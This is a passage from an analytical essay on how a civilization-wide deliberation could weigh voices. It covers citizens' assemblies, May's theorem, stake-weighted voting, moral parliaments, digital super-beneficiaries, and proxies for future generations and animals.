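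The second assembly, on food and climate, met from 17 January to 14 March 2026. It had 105 members from more than 60 countries and held 14 online sessions of three hours each. The 2021 lottery had missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, all badly exposed to climate change. According to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026), the organisers this time gave threatened regions slightly more than their share. No public authority had commissioned the 2021 assembly or promised to respond to it. The new one worked with Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate summit, though governments were still free to ignore its recommendations.

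Its members agreed on 22 "Calls to Action", each with at least 85% support. Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, one of the organisers, gives the results in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the deliberations, and Wilson says nobody engineered this. He may be right, but it is hard to know how far members would have moved if they had heard different experts. Agreement of 85% could come from good deliberation or, as in 2021, from a narrow range of views in the discussion.

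### Whether everyone else must defer blindly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants assemblies drawn by lot to take over much of parliaments' work. A Kirkus review of her 2026 book, *Politics Without Politicians*, quotes her view that electoral representation is "no longer up to the task" in societies of educated citizens. She argues that elections favour extraordinary people, while a lottery gives ordinary people equal access to power. A symposium introduced by Mansbridge describes the design in Landemore's earlier book, *Open Democracy*. A few hundred randomly selected people would deal with all kinds of public business. Everyone else could add items to their agenda, join a permanent online debate and vote in referendums on the central issues.

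An equal chance of being selected by lot means less as the population grows. Revel calculates that in a Belgian region that fills 29 seats by lot from 76,000 citizens every eighteen months, a person's lifetime chance of serving is below 2.3%. If a global assembly drew 1,000 new members by lot every year, someone eligible for sixty years would have a chance of about 1 in 130,000. Landemore concedes that a lottery loses most of its democratic advantage over elections when people cannot plausibly expect a turn. On Revel's account, the remaining benefit is that people who resemble you will probably serve at some point, even if you never do.

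Landemore also appeals to the Hong–Page theorem about diverse groups. In the same symposium, the philosopher Joshua Cohen objects that the theorem assumes everyone is pursuing the same goal. This is a serious problem for a deliberation about values, where people disagree about the goal itself. Someone who believes in moral facts could answer that everybody is at least looking for the same truth, but without moral facts the theorem gives assemblies little support.

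Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to giving such assemblies the power to decide, because everybody else would have to defer to them blindly. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) defines blind deference as relying on someone when I have no reason to expect that they will decide as I would if I had the relevant information and time to think. Her example is a voter who chooses a representative by tossing a coin. I can know nothing about pensions and still sensibly rely on someone who shares my values. But believing that the assembly is wiser than I am isn't enough, because it could decide wisely against everything I want. In science, people may ignore a discredited opinion, but Lafont, like Abizadeh, thinks that people owe a justification to anyone they coerce, and for her it has to engage with that person's actual views.

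Members of the 2026 assembly changed their minds after 42 hours of evidence and argument that the rest of humanity did not hear. The more an assembly's members learn, the less an outsider can predict their decision from how much they resembled her at the start.

Lafont's own test is what I would decide if I were well informed, and defenders of assemblies can reply that a representative sample that has just become well informed is good evidence of that. This reply is strong for people who usually side with the majority. The political theorist Robert Goodin imagines a citizen who accepts a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives her what she wants more often than any other rule would. Lafont agrees that this citizen doesn't defer blindly. But a sample shows what most people would conclude after reflection, and somebody with unusual convictions has good reason to expect she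 would still disagree.

Lafont reads Mansbridge as arguing that citizens don't defer blindly to a body if they have authorised it and can withdraw its authority. Lafont answers that people who appoint a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they may dismiss him later. Mansbridge's argument is weak for a long reflection, whatever its merits in ordinary politics, because withdrawing an assembly's authority would not undo an irreversible choice.

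*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, suggests pairing the assembly with an elected chamber so that the public could examine its proposals before they became law. Landemore's referendums would provide a similar check. Safeguards like these remove much of the disagreement, because the assembly no longer has the last word. Lafont does favour using assemblies to encourage the wider public to participate. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens deliberated about the abortion ban, but the law changed only after a referendum. The same division of labour seems right for a verdict that nobody can repeal.

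### Consulting everyone

Consultation lets people say something of their own, whereas a referendum only lets them answer yes or no to a text that others wrote. The Brussels Times reported in *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* that more than 500 local events and an online platform for proposals accompanied a panel of about 150 randomly selected Europeans advising the European Commission on strengthening democracy. The organisers of the 2026 global assembly have a similar plan. In Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, they argue that around 100 members is better for conversation, and they look to thousands of local assemblies to involve more people.

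The hard part is reading what people send in. If everyone alive wrote 100 words, and 1,000 assembly members read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute, they would need about 18 years, and only one member would have seen each contribution. Reading a random sample would be quicker, but, like a lottery for seats, it would preserve the common views and lose most of the rare ones. Software could sort and summarise everything, but whoever designed it would influence which arguments counted as the same, and an original argument could easily be grouped with a familiar one. Peixoto also worries that attempts to "listen at scale" may seek a public answer that doesn't exist yet, because people may have to reason together before they have a view worth collecting.

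Consultation works best for people with free time, an internet connection and strong opinions, and for campaigns that can get a million supporters to send the same letter. It misses people without a connection and many who assume that nobody wants to hear from them. Paying people to attend local meetings would bring in some of them. Even then, consultation gives people at most a right to be heard. Peixoto notes that participants in deliberative exercises often get to speak, and even reach agreement, without gaining any power over those who govern.

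A reasonable plan would combine several methods. Wide consultation could collect arguments and complaints, and an assembly of several thousand people drawn by lot could write a proposal. All adults would then vote on it before anyone did anything irreversible. States would still matter, mainly because they would have to organise the vote and respect its result. Each vote would count equally, even if one voter's way of life was at risk and another hardly cared about the outcome.

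## How much each voice should count

Suppose three towns of equal size, A, B and C, vote on whether to build a spaceport on A's land. On some common scale of well-being, each resident of A would lose 10 units, and each resident of B and C would gain 2. If everyone votes in their own interest, the proposal passes by two to one, even though it lowers well-being by an average of 2 units per resident.

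Whether this vote was fair depends on what votes are for. If they express people's equality, A lost fairly, but if they protect people's interests, A's residents had too little say, because each had five times as much to lose as anyone else had to gain. Someone who sees the vote as a way to find out what is right may think that more weight should go to the more plausible moral view, and that neither the number of people on each side nor the size of their losses should settle it.

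### Equal votes

The best-known formal argument for counting everyone equally comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Write +1 for a ballot in favour of option *x*, −1 for a ballot in favour of *y*, and 0 for indifference. A voting rule turns a list of ballots into a result, which is a win for *x*, a win for *y* or a tie. May required the following:

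- decisiveness: every possible list of ballots leads to exactly one result;
- anonymity: if voters swap ballots with one another, the result stays the same;
- neutrality: if every voter reverses her ballot, the result reverses too;
- positive responsiveness: if *x* is winning or tied and one voter shifts towards *x*, then *x* wins.

In symbols, anonymity means that

$$f(D_1,\dots,D_n)=f(D_{j(1)},\dots,D_{j(n)})$$

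for every reordering *j* of the *n* voters, where *D<sub>i</sub>* is voter *i*'s ballot and *f* is the rule. Only the number of votes on each side matters, and not whose votes they are. In the spaceport vote, it makes no difference that the votes against came from the people who own the land.

Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the proof. Suppose that equal numbers of people vote for *x* and *y*, and the rule picks *x*. If everyone reverses their ballot, neutrality requires that *y* win. But each side still has the same number of votes, so anonymity requires that *x* win. To avoid this contradiction, the rule must declare a tie whenever the numbers are equal. If one person then shifts towards *x*, positive responsiveness makes *x* win, and further shifts towards *x* keep it winning.

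Hansen also describes rules that violate just one condition each. Counting one voter twice violates anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for one of the options violates neutrality, because it favours the other. Ord's suggestion to require a supermajority for choices that would close off many others also violates neutrality, but for a good reason. May's conditions can therefore be challenged, and a defender of unequal votes will challenge anonymity.

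May's theorem does little to defend equal votes. It assumes anonymity, the condition that the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote, so it cannot show that anonymity is right. The ballots also leave out how much anyone cares or stands to lose, so the theorem identifies the best rule for people who know only which option each voter prefers. It takes the list of voters as given, which becomes a serious problem once people can copy minds. It also applies only to choices between two options. As the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in a passage that Hansen quotes, several voting methods meet May's conditions when there are three or more.

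Equal votes have a practical advantage that the theorem leaves out. Officials need to know only who is entitled to vote and who has already voted. They don't have to judge how important each person's life is to her, or how plausible her moral views are. Every voter can also check that she has the same number of votes as her neighbour.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* observes that if people have a right to take part because a decision affects their interests, it is not obvious that they should all have an equal say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, conclude that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They define a stake as the difference the options would make to how well someone's life goes, so feeling strongly about the question isn't enough to earn extra votes.

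If each resident's vote in the spaceport case has a weight equal to her stake, every 10 votes against the proposal face only 4 in favour, and it fails. Weighting by stakes gives the result with the higher total well-being here, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this is no accident. Let *I<sub>i</sub>(x)* be how well person *i* fares under option *x*. In a choice between *x* and *y*, her vote has the weight

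$$w_i(x,y)=\left|f(I_i(x))-f(I_i(y))\right|.$$

The simplest version leaves out *f* and uses the plain difference in well-being. The votes for *x* then add up to the total its supporters would gain if *x* won, and the votes for *y* add up to the total its supporters would lose. So *x* wins exactly when it produces more total well-being than *y*.

The function *f* can give priority to people who are worse off. For example, a plan might lower one rich person from 100 units to 81 and raise two poor people from 4 units to 9 each. If the weights are plain differences, the plan loses 19 to 10. If *f* is the square root, the rich person's weight is 10 − 9 = 1 and each poor person's is 3 − 2 = 1, so the plan wins 2 to 1.

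Weighting by stakes also prevents some of the odd results of majority rule. In an example from Angell and Huseby, three people vote on three issues, each of which matters immensely to a different one of them and very little to the other two. Suppose each measure would make one person 10 units better off and each of the others 1 unit worse off. With equal votes, all three measures fail by two to one, even though everyone would be 8 units better off if all three passed. With stake weights, each measure passes by 10 to 2. Because weighted votes rank options by a single number, they also can't produce a cycle in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

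Brighouse and Fleurbaey have two further arguments that do not depend on totals. The first is that equal respect supports equal power only when people have roughly equal stakes, as they do in most general elections. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes can let people who are hardly affected outvote those with the most to lose. The second argument is from autonomy. Nobody else gets to vote on what you believe or where you live, because you are the one with a stake in it, and towns decide local matters for a similar reason. They add that every election so far has used unequal weights, since people outside the electorate have a weight of zero.

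Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that measuring stakes accurately would not remove the need for a vote, because a person's stake shows how much a decision matters to her, but not which option would be better for her. The organisers of a long reflection might know, for instance, that altering human nature would deeply affect a religious community, without knowing whether its members would welcome the change.

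But their theorem also assumes that people vote for their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't worry about people who vote for the common good instead, because they expect those votes to help the better options win. That is less reassuring in a long reflection, where people disagree about what the common good is. A livestock farmer has a lot to lose if the verdict condemns farming animals, but that doesn't make his view of how much animals matter more likely to be right.

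### Who would measure the stakes

Comparing a lost home with a lost chance to explore space requires an account of what makes a life go well. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that this account should come from a theory of justice. This is circular in a long reflection, because people would be deliberating partly to find out which theory of justice is correct.

Angell and Huseby make a similar objection about ordinary politics. They argue that people who disagree about justice should settle the disagreement together, and that weights derived from one conception of justice would settle part of it before anyone voted. They would instead weight votes by how much a decision affects each person's interests, because they think people should be co-authors of the decisions that shape their lives. This doesn't require a complete theory of justice, but it still treats autonomy as especially important. Participants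 who care more about holiness or happiness could object that the weights were biased against them.

Another danger is that whoever measures stakes will do so in their own favour. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention old voting systems that excluded people without property, partly on the ground that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. Those who ran such systems mostly had property themselves. Angell and Huseby deny that their version would let the rich dominate, since a billionaire may have less at stake in losing a large sum than a poor community has in losing its traditional way of life. That is right in principle, but officials would have to compare the two losses correctly, and Angell and Huseby concede that collecting the information might intrude on people's privacy.

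If officials ask people how much they have at stake, people have a reason to exaggerate. If the residents of B and C each claim a stake of 6, they have 12 votes against A's 10, and the spaceport goes ahead. A's residents can respond by claiming 20. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, nobody gains by voting insincerely in a choice between two options, but the lying would happen earlier, when people report their stakes.

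One remedy is to give everyone the same budget of votes to spread over many decisions. Angell and Huseby discuss such a proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca. In the example with three people and three issues, each person could have 12 votes and put 10 on the issue she cares about most and 1 on each of the others. All three measures would then pass. Someone who claimed that everything was vitally important would gain nothing, because she would still have only 12 votes.

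Angell and Huseby reject the proposal as an ideal because it equalises voting power for its own sake, regardless of how that power affects people's lives. Someone with little at stake in anything would have as many votes as someone whose whole future depended on several decisions. The budget would also make no difference in a single vote on the whole verdict, because everyone would spend all their votes on it. It would work better earlier, while people were still deciding the parts of a proposal separately.

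### Beings with enormous stakes

Accurate measurement would create its own problem if some beings had far more at stake than any human. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than any human does. Nozick had called such beings utility monsters and used them as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in many ways, so at least one of these ways is likely to be possible on most accounts of well-being.

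A digital mind could have more at stake than a human because it can feel more intense pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, but engineers who design minds need not keep to that limit. A digital mind could also have more at stake because it needs less energy to live. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If they all voted on who should get that energy, the human would have one month of life at stake and each digital mind would have twelve. If votes were weighted by stake, one digital mind could outvote eleven humans who each had a month at stake.

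A committed utilitarian might accept this result, since the larger stakes are real. Anyone who supports proportionality for the sake of autonomy should be more troubled, because humans could lose nearly all control over decisions that affect their survival. Giving priority to the worse off wouldn't reliably help humans. It would reduce the weight of a super-beneficiary that already had an excellent life, but one that lacked resources might be among the worst off and so be given more weight.

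Another response is to rescale everyone's preferences so that each being has about the same overall influence. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods might give a digital thermostat, if it counts as having preferences at all, the same weight as a complex mind. They add that the methods ignore the emotions by which people normally judge how strong a desire is, and may not give powerful parties enough reason to cooperate, since those parties would get the same weight as others who had no alternative to an agreement. Weights based on bargaining power would solve this last problem but would disadvantage the weak.

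A simpler safeguard would cap how much any one voter's stake could count. Applying the same cap to humans and digital minds would avoid treating them differently merely because one runs on a computer. But the cap would discard some of the information that stake weights are meant to capture, and it would not limit the combined votes of very large numbers of minds that each stayed below it. Shulman and Bostrom put more hope in dividing resources so that both humans and digital minds do well than in any voting formula.

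### Seats for moral theories

A moral parliament gives weight to moral theories instead of people. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it in detail. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, and she does what they decide.

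Suppose the spaceport case has a third option, a smaller port on land that nobody owns. Each resident of A would lose 3 units, mainly because of the noise, and each resident of B and C would gain 1. Suppose also that there are three moral views. On the welfare view (50% credence), only total well-being matters. On the discovery view (30%), exploring the universe matters most. On the consent view (20%), taking people's land against their will is wrong, and imposing noise on them is a much smaller wrong. The table shows how good each option is on each view, from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best.

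| Moral view | Delegates | Full port | Smaller port | No port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 50 | 0 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Discovery | 30 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Consent | 20 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

If the option with the most votes won, the welfare and consent delegates would have 70 votes for building nothing, and they could ignore the discovery delegates. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's share of the votes is its chance of winning. Without a deal, there would be a 70% chance of no port and a 30% chance of the full port. The average result would be 7 on the welfare view, 3 on the discovery view and 7 on the consent view. Agreeing on the smaller port would give 8.3, 7 and 8, so every delegate has reason to prefer it to the lottery. Even a small minority can bargain, because each of its votes adds to the chance of an outcome that the majority wants to avoid.

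The idea of a parliament doesn't determine exactly which deal the delegates would reach. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, examines a version that uses the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. It selects the option or lottery *x* that maximises

$$\prod_i\left(u_i(x)-u_i(d)\right)^{a_i},$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the credence in theory *i*, *u<sub>i</sub>(x)* is how good *x* is according to that theory, and *d* is the lottery that follows if there is no deal. In the spaceport case, this gives about an 81% chance of the smaller port and a 19% chance of no port. The 70 delegates who would rather build nothing are in a strong position, so they don't give up their preferred option completely.

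Newberry and Ord add a step to keep an unpopular option from winning by luck. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins, which here would be the smaller port. This works for imaginary delegates, but human delegates would find out that the lottery was fake, and the majority would then stop making concessions, so a real parliament would need a real lottery. If bargaining in the spaceport case failed, that lottery would have a 30% chance of choosing an option that delegates holding 70% of the seats ranked last, which is hard to accept for an irreversible decision.

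Bargaining also needs enough options or issues to trade. Greaves imagines someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than not eating it, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. If those are her only two options, Nash's solution is for her to eat meat with a probability of 90%, although many people would say she should play safe and not eat it. The solution doesn't account for how much more is at stake if the less likely view is correct.

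The same feature protects the parliament from theories that make extreme claims. A rival approach multiplies the credence in each theory by how much is at stake by that theory's own account. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory that says killing even the smallest insect is as bad as killing a person. Under the rival approach, this theory could dominate someone's decisions even if she thought it almost certainly false, much as a super-beneficiary could dominate a vote weighted by stakes. In a moral parliament, it would get no more seats than its credence justified. But because the parliament doesn't compare stakes across theories, when it considers options two at a time, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, though they think almost any method that prevents extreme theories from dominating must have some such defect.

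### Whose credences, and which theories

A person can consult her own credences in moral theories, but somebody has to decide how to produce a civilization's. If a panel of philosophers set them, the panel would in effect control the parliament. Averaging everyone's credences would be fairer, but it would amount to giving each person one vote to divide among the theories.

How the organisers arrive at the credences also determines whether groups can gain seats by growing. Suppose 20 out of 100 people hold the consent view, and their number doubles while everyone else's stays the same. Their share of an ordinary vote would rise from 20% to 33% (40 out of 120). In a moral parliament, their view would keep its 20 seats, because having more adherents doesn't by itself make a theory more likely to be true. This is an advantage over equal votes and stake weights, but it disappears if the credences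 are averages over the population, since those rise with the number of believers.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate theory. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests. If she followed the single theory she thought most likely, she would be an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. A moral parliament avoids this absurd result because the 90% of delegates who are utilitarian can vote together, even if they represent ten different versions.

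That is a good answer when the credences are already settled, but a long reflection would have to settle them first. A natural way to begin would be to give every serious theory the same number of seats, but a school of thought could then gain seats by splitting into ten slightly different versions. To prevent this, the organisers would have to decide which differences between theories matter, and moral philosophers disagree about that too.

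A moral parliament also gives no seat to the people whose land is at issue. The welfare and consent views protect A's residents, but if people lost confidence in those views, the residents would have no vote of their own to object with. Someone who values participation because it treats people as equals will therefore find the moral parliament inadequate, however good its decisions are.

### Combining the methods

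With all three options available, each method gives a different result in the spaceport case. Equal votes lead to the full port, which beats either alternative by two to one. Stake weights lead to no port, which beats the full port by 10 to 4 and the smaller port by 3 to 2. The moral parliament most likely chooses the smaller port.

Arrhenius distinguishes a normative ideal, what people should ultimately aim for, from a decision method, a practical way of getting there. For example, a utilitarian can reasonably keep her promises without calculating the effects each time. Proportionality to stakes is more convincing as an ideal than as a method of counting ballots. Its supporters could use equal votes for most decisions and give special powers to groups that obviously have much more at stake, such as a veto for A over the use of its own land. This would need only rough judgements about stakes,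 and Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves describe their principle as a general guideline.

The moral parliament could help people look for compromises. An assembly drafting a proposal could try out different credences and see which options did fairly well under all of them. It might discover the smaller port this way and put it to a vote in which everyone counted equally. Mistakes about the credences would then do less harm, because voters could still reject the proposal.

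A more formal combination would require two chambers to approve each proposal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention two-chamber systems among the arrangements that can protect minorities from a majority with little at stake. If votes were equal in one chamber and weighted by stakes in the other, the towns would build nothing, because the second chamber would reject both ports. If the second chamber were a moral parliament, the smaller port could pass in both, provided the delegates had struck their deal.

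Either combination makes it easier to block a proposal than to pass one, so it violates May's neutrality condition. That is a sensible precaution when a proposal is irreversible and waiting is safe, but it is riskier when delay lets someone else act first, as in settling space.

A chamber weighted by stakes would also be hard to fill. If each expected future person had as much at stake as a person alive today, living people would get only about one vote in 10,000. Proxies would have to cast nearly all the votes for people not yet born.

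## Speaking for future generations and animals

A client can hire a lawyer, tell her what he wants and sack her if she ignores him. Someone who spoke in the long reflection for people born in 2300, or for hens, would have clients who could do none of this. She would be a proxy, someone who takes part on behalf of beings who can neither appoint nor dismiss her. Assume for now that the same people will be born whatever the deliberation decides, so that each of them can gain or lose by it. (In practice, decisions also affect who is born, which makes it harder to say whom a proxy is speaking for.)

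The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes authorization as the process by which a representative gets her position, and accountability as the power of the people she represents to punish her or make her respond to them. Substantive representation means acting in their interest, however she got her position.

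Future generations and animals cannot authorize anyone to represent them. Other people can appoint a proxy for them, but the proxy then owes her position to those people. The Dutch Party for the Animals has held seats in the national parliament since 2006 because humans vote for it. If those voters lost interest in animals, the animals could not keep the party in parliament.

A proxy for future generations or animals can still be accountable in a limited way. Jane Mansbridge distinguishes the threat of punishment from the duty to explain what one did and why. American voters cannot dismiss Supreme Court justices, for example, but the justices publish their reasons. A proxy could likewise owe an explanation to an assembly or the public, though not to the beings she speaks for.

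That leaves substantive representation. Pitkin held that a representative need not follow the wishes of the people she represents, but that those wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". Future people and animals both meet this condition, in different ways. Someone born in 2300 may have firm opinions about what his proxy did, but he will form them too late to influence her. A hen can object today, in a limited way. Experimenters have found that hens will push through heavy doors to reach a nest before laying, which is good evidence against any proxy who claims that they don't mind a bare cage. But a hen cannot correct a proxy who misinterprets such evidence.

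An older theory of representation did not depend on the wishes of the people represented. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, describes how the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke thought Birmingham could be represented in Parliament without electing anyone, because Bristol's members stood for the trading interest that Birmingham shared. Burke believed such interests existed apart from the people they affected, so he spoke of the agricultural interest rather than the interests of farmers. A proxy for animals who thought this way could defend "the salmon interest" by keeping stocks high without caring how any salmon lived or died. Unlike salmon, the people of Birmingham could protest, and they got their own members of Parliament in 1832.

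### Choosing proxies by likeness

If future people can't choose their proxies, perhaps others can work out whom they would have chosen. In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams propose that a legitimate representative is one whom future generations could reasonably be expected to approve of if they could. They model this on medicine, where a relative may consent for an unconscious patient but is supposed to ask what the patient would have agreed to.

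Anyone could claim that future people would approve of them, so Byskov and Hyams derive two more usable tests. The first is likeness, which means that a representative needs to know how it feels to live with floods, hunger or disease. Advisers can't easily supply that experience, though they can explain the science. The second is motivation. Ambitious people can fake concern for the unborn, so Byskov and Hyams suggest selecting for shared experience, which tends to produce real concern. Psychologists have found that people who share an experience with others often feel more empathy for them, and that empathy makes people more willing to help. Both tests therefore favour people from communities that climate change has already harmed.

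Byskov and Hyams consider the objection that such communities would want quick relief, perhaps funded by debt that later generations would inherit. They answer that the two groups often need the same things, since reducing inequality now would also leave later people less vulnerable, and that empathy would restrain the representatives when interests diverge. Another objection is that rich countries would have to appoint foreigners. Byskov and Hyams reply that climate change has already hurt people in most countries, and that international bodies could give extra weight to the hardest hit.

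The appeal to empathy is the weakest part of this argument. *The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä, 2024) points out that future people have no identities yet, so others can describe their interests only in abstract and statistical terms, which rarely arouse empathy. The studies that Byskov and Hyams cite include work on how people respond to rape victims, who are real and can be pictured. A farmer who lost her crops to drought may feel strongly for a farmer in the next valley but not much for the population of 2150.

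The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it looks, because a relative can remember what the patient said about ventilators, but nobody has met the people of 2300. Byskov and Hyams mention an argument by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that hypothetical agreement adds nothing, because saying that someone would have accepted an arrangement is another way of calling it fair. They don't say whether they agree. If Dworkin is right, their first test only requires proxies to weigh future interests fairly, and imagining the consent of the unborn adds nothing to that requirement.

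The proposal is still a good one for climate planning. Floods will hurt people in 2150 much as they do now, and someone who has lived through one knows things that a hydrologist doesn't. Byskov and Hyams limit their claim to climate policy and note that their argument favours having different representatives for different issues. A long reflection would cover many questions on which nobody alive resembles the people affected, such as how to live on another planet or whether to alter human nature. Its verdict might also shape what later people approve of. A proxy who helped to design a population that agreed with her would easily pass the test of hypothetical acceptance, so the test fails where proxies would have the most power.

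Choosing young people instead relies on a different similarity, which is that they will live through more of the future. Setälä doubts that they reliably care more about it than adults do. She thinks their presence might do more good by making the adults think about later generations.

### Offices for future generations

Setälä distinguishes two ways of failing future people. Misrepresentation is getting their interests wrong, and negligence is giving those interests too little weight, even when everyone knows what they are. Three countries have tried to reduce negligence by employing an official to object to it.

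Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006. He could give opinions on bills and was entitled to time to prepare them, which let him delay legislation but not block it. The office lasted for one parliamentary term and has not returned. Setälä reports that the official reason for abolishing it was doubt about whether the commissioner could legitimately represent future people, but she suspects that he had offended powerful interests.

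Hungary's parliament created a stronger office, which began work in 2008. The commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, could investigate complaints, demand documents and challenge environmental permits in court, but he could not veto laws. When a new constitution took effect in January 2012, the separate office ended and the commissioner became a deputy to the general ombudsman, with less freedom to act alone. The post has been a deputy position for much longer than it was independent.

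The Welsh commissioner has the weakest formal powers of the three and has kept his independence. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act of 2015, public bodies must set long-term objectives, and the commissioner can review how well they pursue them and make recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, but he cannot overrule or fine it. In *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, an article for the news site Nation.Cymru, Price credits the office with influence on the school curriculum, transport and river pollution. A seaweed farm also used the Act to appeal successfully against a short licence. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Before the 2026 election, the commissioner, Derek Walker, told the Welsh parliament in evidence that progress on the country's well-being indicators was slow and uneven, according to Business News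 Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*. In *A Warning from the Future*, written after the election, Walker (2026) welcomed a new government whose commitments on food, energy and nature reflected some of his recommendations.

In a chapter of *The Long View* (Cargill and John 2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that offices with decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. Wales fits the pattern, but these are only three cases, and neither of the abolished offices had a veto over legislation. Hungary also merged its separate ombudsman for minorities into the general office at the same time, so Fülöp's powers may not have been the reason his post was abolished.

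Walker's work shows how hard misrepresentation is to detect. During the COP31 climate summit, he called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until the government had issued national guidance. Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that Walker had commissioned a poll in which 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' effect on water, energy and other natural resources. The pause may be wise, but the poll measured only the opinions of living people. People born in 2060 might be glad of the water or sorry to have missed the investment. Nobody can ask them, and an official who guessed wrong would hear no complaint from them.

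### Asking people to play the future

In 2017, Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues published a laboratory experiment, run in Japan, on having some participants in a negotiation speak as members of a future generation. The approach is part of a programme called Future Design. Groups of three students took turns as successive generations. Each group chose between an option that paid it more and one that left more for later groups, and then divided the money among its members.

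Suppose the selfish option pays a group 36 units and the sustainable one pays 27, and each selfish choice lowers both payments by 9 for every later group. If five groups in a row choose selfishly, they get 36, 27, 18, 9 and 0, a total of 90. If all five choose sustainably, they get 27 each, a total of 135. But the first group still gets 9 units less by choosing sustainably, and no later group can reward it.

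When all three members of a group negotiated as themselves, 28% of groups chose the sustainable option. When the experimenters asked one member of each group to speak for future generations, 60% did. That is a large effect for a simple instruction that gave the member no extra votes.

Part of the effect may come from students doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. The sums were also small, and a town that has to raise its taxes might be harder to persuade. The experiment's main limit here is that everybody knew the later groups wanted money, so the proxies could reduce negligence but had almost no opportunity to misrepresent anyone. In a deliberation about values, much of the dispute is about what later people will want.

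Setälä describes a field test by Keishiro Hara and colleagues, including Saijo, that came closer to real politics. Residents of the Japanese town of Yahaba discussed plans reaching to 2060, with half of them playing future residents and wearing special clothing for the role. The exercise changed which policies the participants put first and brought out conflicts between present and future interests that they might otherwise have missed. It could not show whether those playing future residents had judged correctly what people in 2060 would want. Setälä suggests putting several such representatives into a larger and more varied assembly, where others can challenge their assumptions, and letting them meet separately first to work out what they think.

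### Animals as members or as constituents

Animals are easier to represent than future people in one respect, because they already exist. The main theories differ on whether animals' claim to representation depends on their relationship to human society.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens, because humans brought them into their communities and bred them to depend on people. Wild animals form their own communities, which humans should treat somewhat like foreign nations, with a right to their territory. Animals such as pigeons and urban foxes, which live among people without belonging to anyone, would be residents with secure rights but fewer ties. Donaldson and Kymlicka think citizenship never required the ability to read a manifesto. People with severe cognitive disabilities take part in shared life through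 others who know them well and can interpret what they want, and a person who lives with a cow can do much the same for her.

Alasdair Cochrane (*Sentientist Politics*, 2018) objects to basing rights on group membership. In his view, if a dairy cow and a wild deer have the same infected wound, the pain gives both the same claim to consideration. Donaldson and Kymlicka would say we owe the cow a vet because she is a fellow citizen, but their respect for wild communities would usually count against treating the deer. Cochrane might also leave the deer alone, but only if catching it would do more harm than good. He wants legislatures to include representatives whose only job is to speak for animals' interests, wherever the animals live.

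The membership model better explains how a proxy could understand the animal she speaks for. She watches it for years and notices when it is afraid. This works for a dog or a small herd, but the world has about 27 billion chickens, and most of them live for only a few weeks. Proxies for so many animals would have to rely on welfare science, as Cochrane's representatives would. The model also handles wild animals poorly in a civilization-wide deliberation. It gives them something like sovereignty, which protects them against a verdict to drain a marsh, but foreign nations don't normally get seats. A verdict on whether to reduce the suffering that predators and parasites cause would need somebody to speak for the animals on both sides. For a deliberation of this scope, Cochrane's arrangement is the better starting point, with people who know particular animals as witnesses.

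From 1992, the canton of Zurich had a modest version of an animal representative, a lawyer it employed to act for animals in criminal cases. The lawyer could read the files, call for evidence and appeal, much as a lawyer for a human victim might. The last holder of the post, Antoine Goetschel, became famous in early 2010 for an unsuccessful case on behalf of a dead pike, brought because the angler who caught it had taken about ten minutes to land it.

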